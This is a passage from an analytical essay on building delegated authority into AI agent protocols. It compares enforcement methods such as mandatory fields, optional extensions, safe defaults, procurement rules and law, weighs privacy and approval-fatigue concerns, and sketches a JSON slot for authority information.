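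Their estimate that the gap could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months has much weaker support. It relies mainly on one precedent, that ERC-8004 added reputation about six months after researchers identified it as missing. But the order of events is unclear, because the paper they cite is from November 2025 and already discusses ERC-8004, which was drafted in August. They also report that nobody had yet proposed a governance extension for A2A. The forecast covers December 2026 to June 2027, and it would be hard to prove wrong because they don't define "significantly".

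### How long each method keeps working

The people who want these properties in agent protocols have several ways to get them there, and some stop working much sooner than others:

| Method | What it does well | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory core field | Gives a missing field a clear meaning | When server owners would lose too much by refusing old clients |
| Optional extension | Lets willing companies start immediately | When too many partners lack it for anyone to insist on it |
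| Safe defaults in official kits | Reach developers who don't read the rules | When many programs use old kits or none |
| Free verification tools | Make checking cheap and easy | When the remaining problem is a lack of incentive |
| Conformance tests | Find programs that break the rules | When owners can ignore the results |
| Procurement rules | Make sales depend on the feature | When the buyer can't manage without the supplier |
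| Law | Reaches companies with no incentive of their own | When exemptions cover most systems in use |

Mandatory fields become hard to enforce early on because server owners can make money by accepting old clients that don't send them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a server handles 10,000 orders a month and gains 5 cents from each, even after allowing for losses on orders without proof of approval. If supporting old clients costs $50 a month, the owner will keep accepting them as long as they place more than 1,000 orders, and will enforce the field only once 90% of orders come from updated clients. If the server grows to 100,000 orders and the other figures stay the same, that threshold rises to 99%. The owner of a popular server therefore has more reason to tolerate old clients, even though a mistake there could affect more people.

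An optional extension avoids this problem because no one has to refuse partners that lack it. It can work well in a small group, such as a bank and the shops it serves, if the bank requires it. In a large open network, most partners will lack the extension, so a company that requires it will lose business.

Safe defaults reach even developers who don't read the specification. An official kit could, for example, block a purchasing tool until the developer connects it to an approval screen. Such a default is easiest to introduce while few programs depend on the old behaviour. Later, it would break existing programs, and many developers would turn it off or stay on the old kit. NIST's post similarly warns that consumers will keep giving agents their own passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

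Free tools and tests can still help after a protocol has spread, as free certificates did for HTTPS. A free service could check a token's chain and report whether the manager had withdrawn the permission. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people used to an insecure product may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even at a price they would have paid had there been no alternative. Free tools help overcome this reluctance, but someone still has to fund them. Tests are weaker because they can show that a program sends an approval field, but not that anyone read the approval request.

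Unlike the other methods, procurement and law often gain force as adoption grows. A government that buys many agents can demand more than one that is testing its first, at least until it depends on a single vendor. Legislators may also act only after they have seen harm. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage rollbacks if the benefits outweigh the costs to businesses, and compare this to the US law that lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. But buyers and legislators can't require a method until it is finished.

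### The case against fixing the method early

No method for delegated authority is finished yet. Besides the six sets of rules from Prasad and colleagues, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes another way to show who acts for whom across organisations. An IETF working group has adopted the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which gives it more standing, though adoption only begins the group's review. If MCP's maintainers chose one of these methods now, they might have to support it for years after finding a serious flaw, as they are doing with Dynamic Client Registration.

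Heavy requirements could also push people towards a weaker alternative, such as another protocol or the manager's own password. NIST reports that people already often give their passwords to their agents. An agent using the manager's password would look to the bank like an ordinary customer, with no agent identifier, no $60 limit and no way to withdraw its access except by changing the password. If half of users avoided a strict rule this way, users could be less safe overall than under a modest rule that nearly everyone followed.

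Requiring approval has a similar weakness. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the tired victim accepts one. If an agent asks permission fifty times a day, its log could be full of valid approvals but offer little evidence that anyone considered the requests.

Another objection to identifiers is that they can enable surveillance even when they work perfectly. A supplier that sees the same identifier every day can learn when a restaurant is busy and what it can afford. Companies that share their records can follow one agent across all of them. *AI Agent Authorization* (Liu, 2026) lists this linking of identities as a privacy concern, along with what a delegation chain reveals. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use leaked records to find valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

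An agent could use a different identifier with each company, while a trusted registry kept the list that connects them. A supplier and a bank could then no longer combine their records by identifier alone, though times and amounts might still reveal that the records belong to the same agent. Investigators would have to go to the registry before they could trace an attack across several companies. That extra step seems acceptable for ordinary purchases, but the registry would become a valuable target for thieves and governments.

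### Reserving a place without choosing a method

Designers could reserve a place for this information now and leave the method open. In Vienna, Justin Richer described a framework as a set of slots for identity and authorisation groups to fill, according to the IETF minutes. Artur Hecker suggested that the protocol should perhaps attempt no more than some basic information and pointers to blocks whose contents it doesn't define. For delegated authority, such a slot might look like this:

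```json
"authority": {
  "method": "https://standards.example/actor-chain/v1",
  "mustUnderstand": true,
  "issuer": "https://auth.restaurant.example",
  "grant": "g-7",
  "expires": "2026-10-05T11:00:00Z",
  "value": "eyJhbGciOi..."
}
```

The protocol would define every name here but not the contents of `value`, which depend on `method`. If researchers found a flaw in version 1 of the method, companies could move to version 2 without changing the rest of the message. `mustUnderstand` requires a server to refuse the request if it doesn't recognise the method.

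The slot also needs regular use to stay usable. Clients could occasionally send unknown methods with `mustUnderstand` set to false, much as browsers send unknown values to keep TLS flexible. A correct server should ignore these methods. Clients couldn't do this with `mustUnderstand` set to true, because a correct server would refuse real orders. Conformance tests would have to check for those refusals.

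This answers the objection about unproven methods better than it answers the others. An optional slot puts little burden on developers, but it protects nobody until they fill it. A fixed `grant` identifier could help companies track a user, so the authorisation server would have to give each company a different one. Even an open slot contains assumptions. The one above has room for only one issuer, which would be a problem if a purchase needed permission from both the restaurant and its parent company. Eliot Lear warned in Vienna that frameworks sometimes go unused, though he thought one or two working parts would still be worth having.

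Revocation requires someone to run a service that can tell a bank whether `g-7` is still valid, so reserving a field for it isn't enough. But designers could already require every delegated permission to expire no later than the permission it came from, and to include an address where others can check whether it is still valid. Both rules would work with any of the competing methods for recording the chain of permissions.
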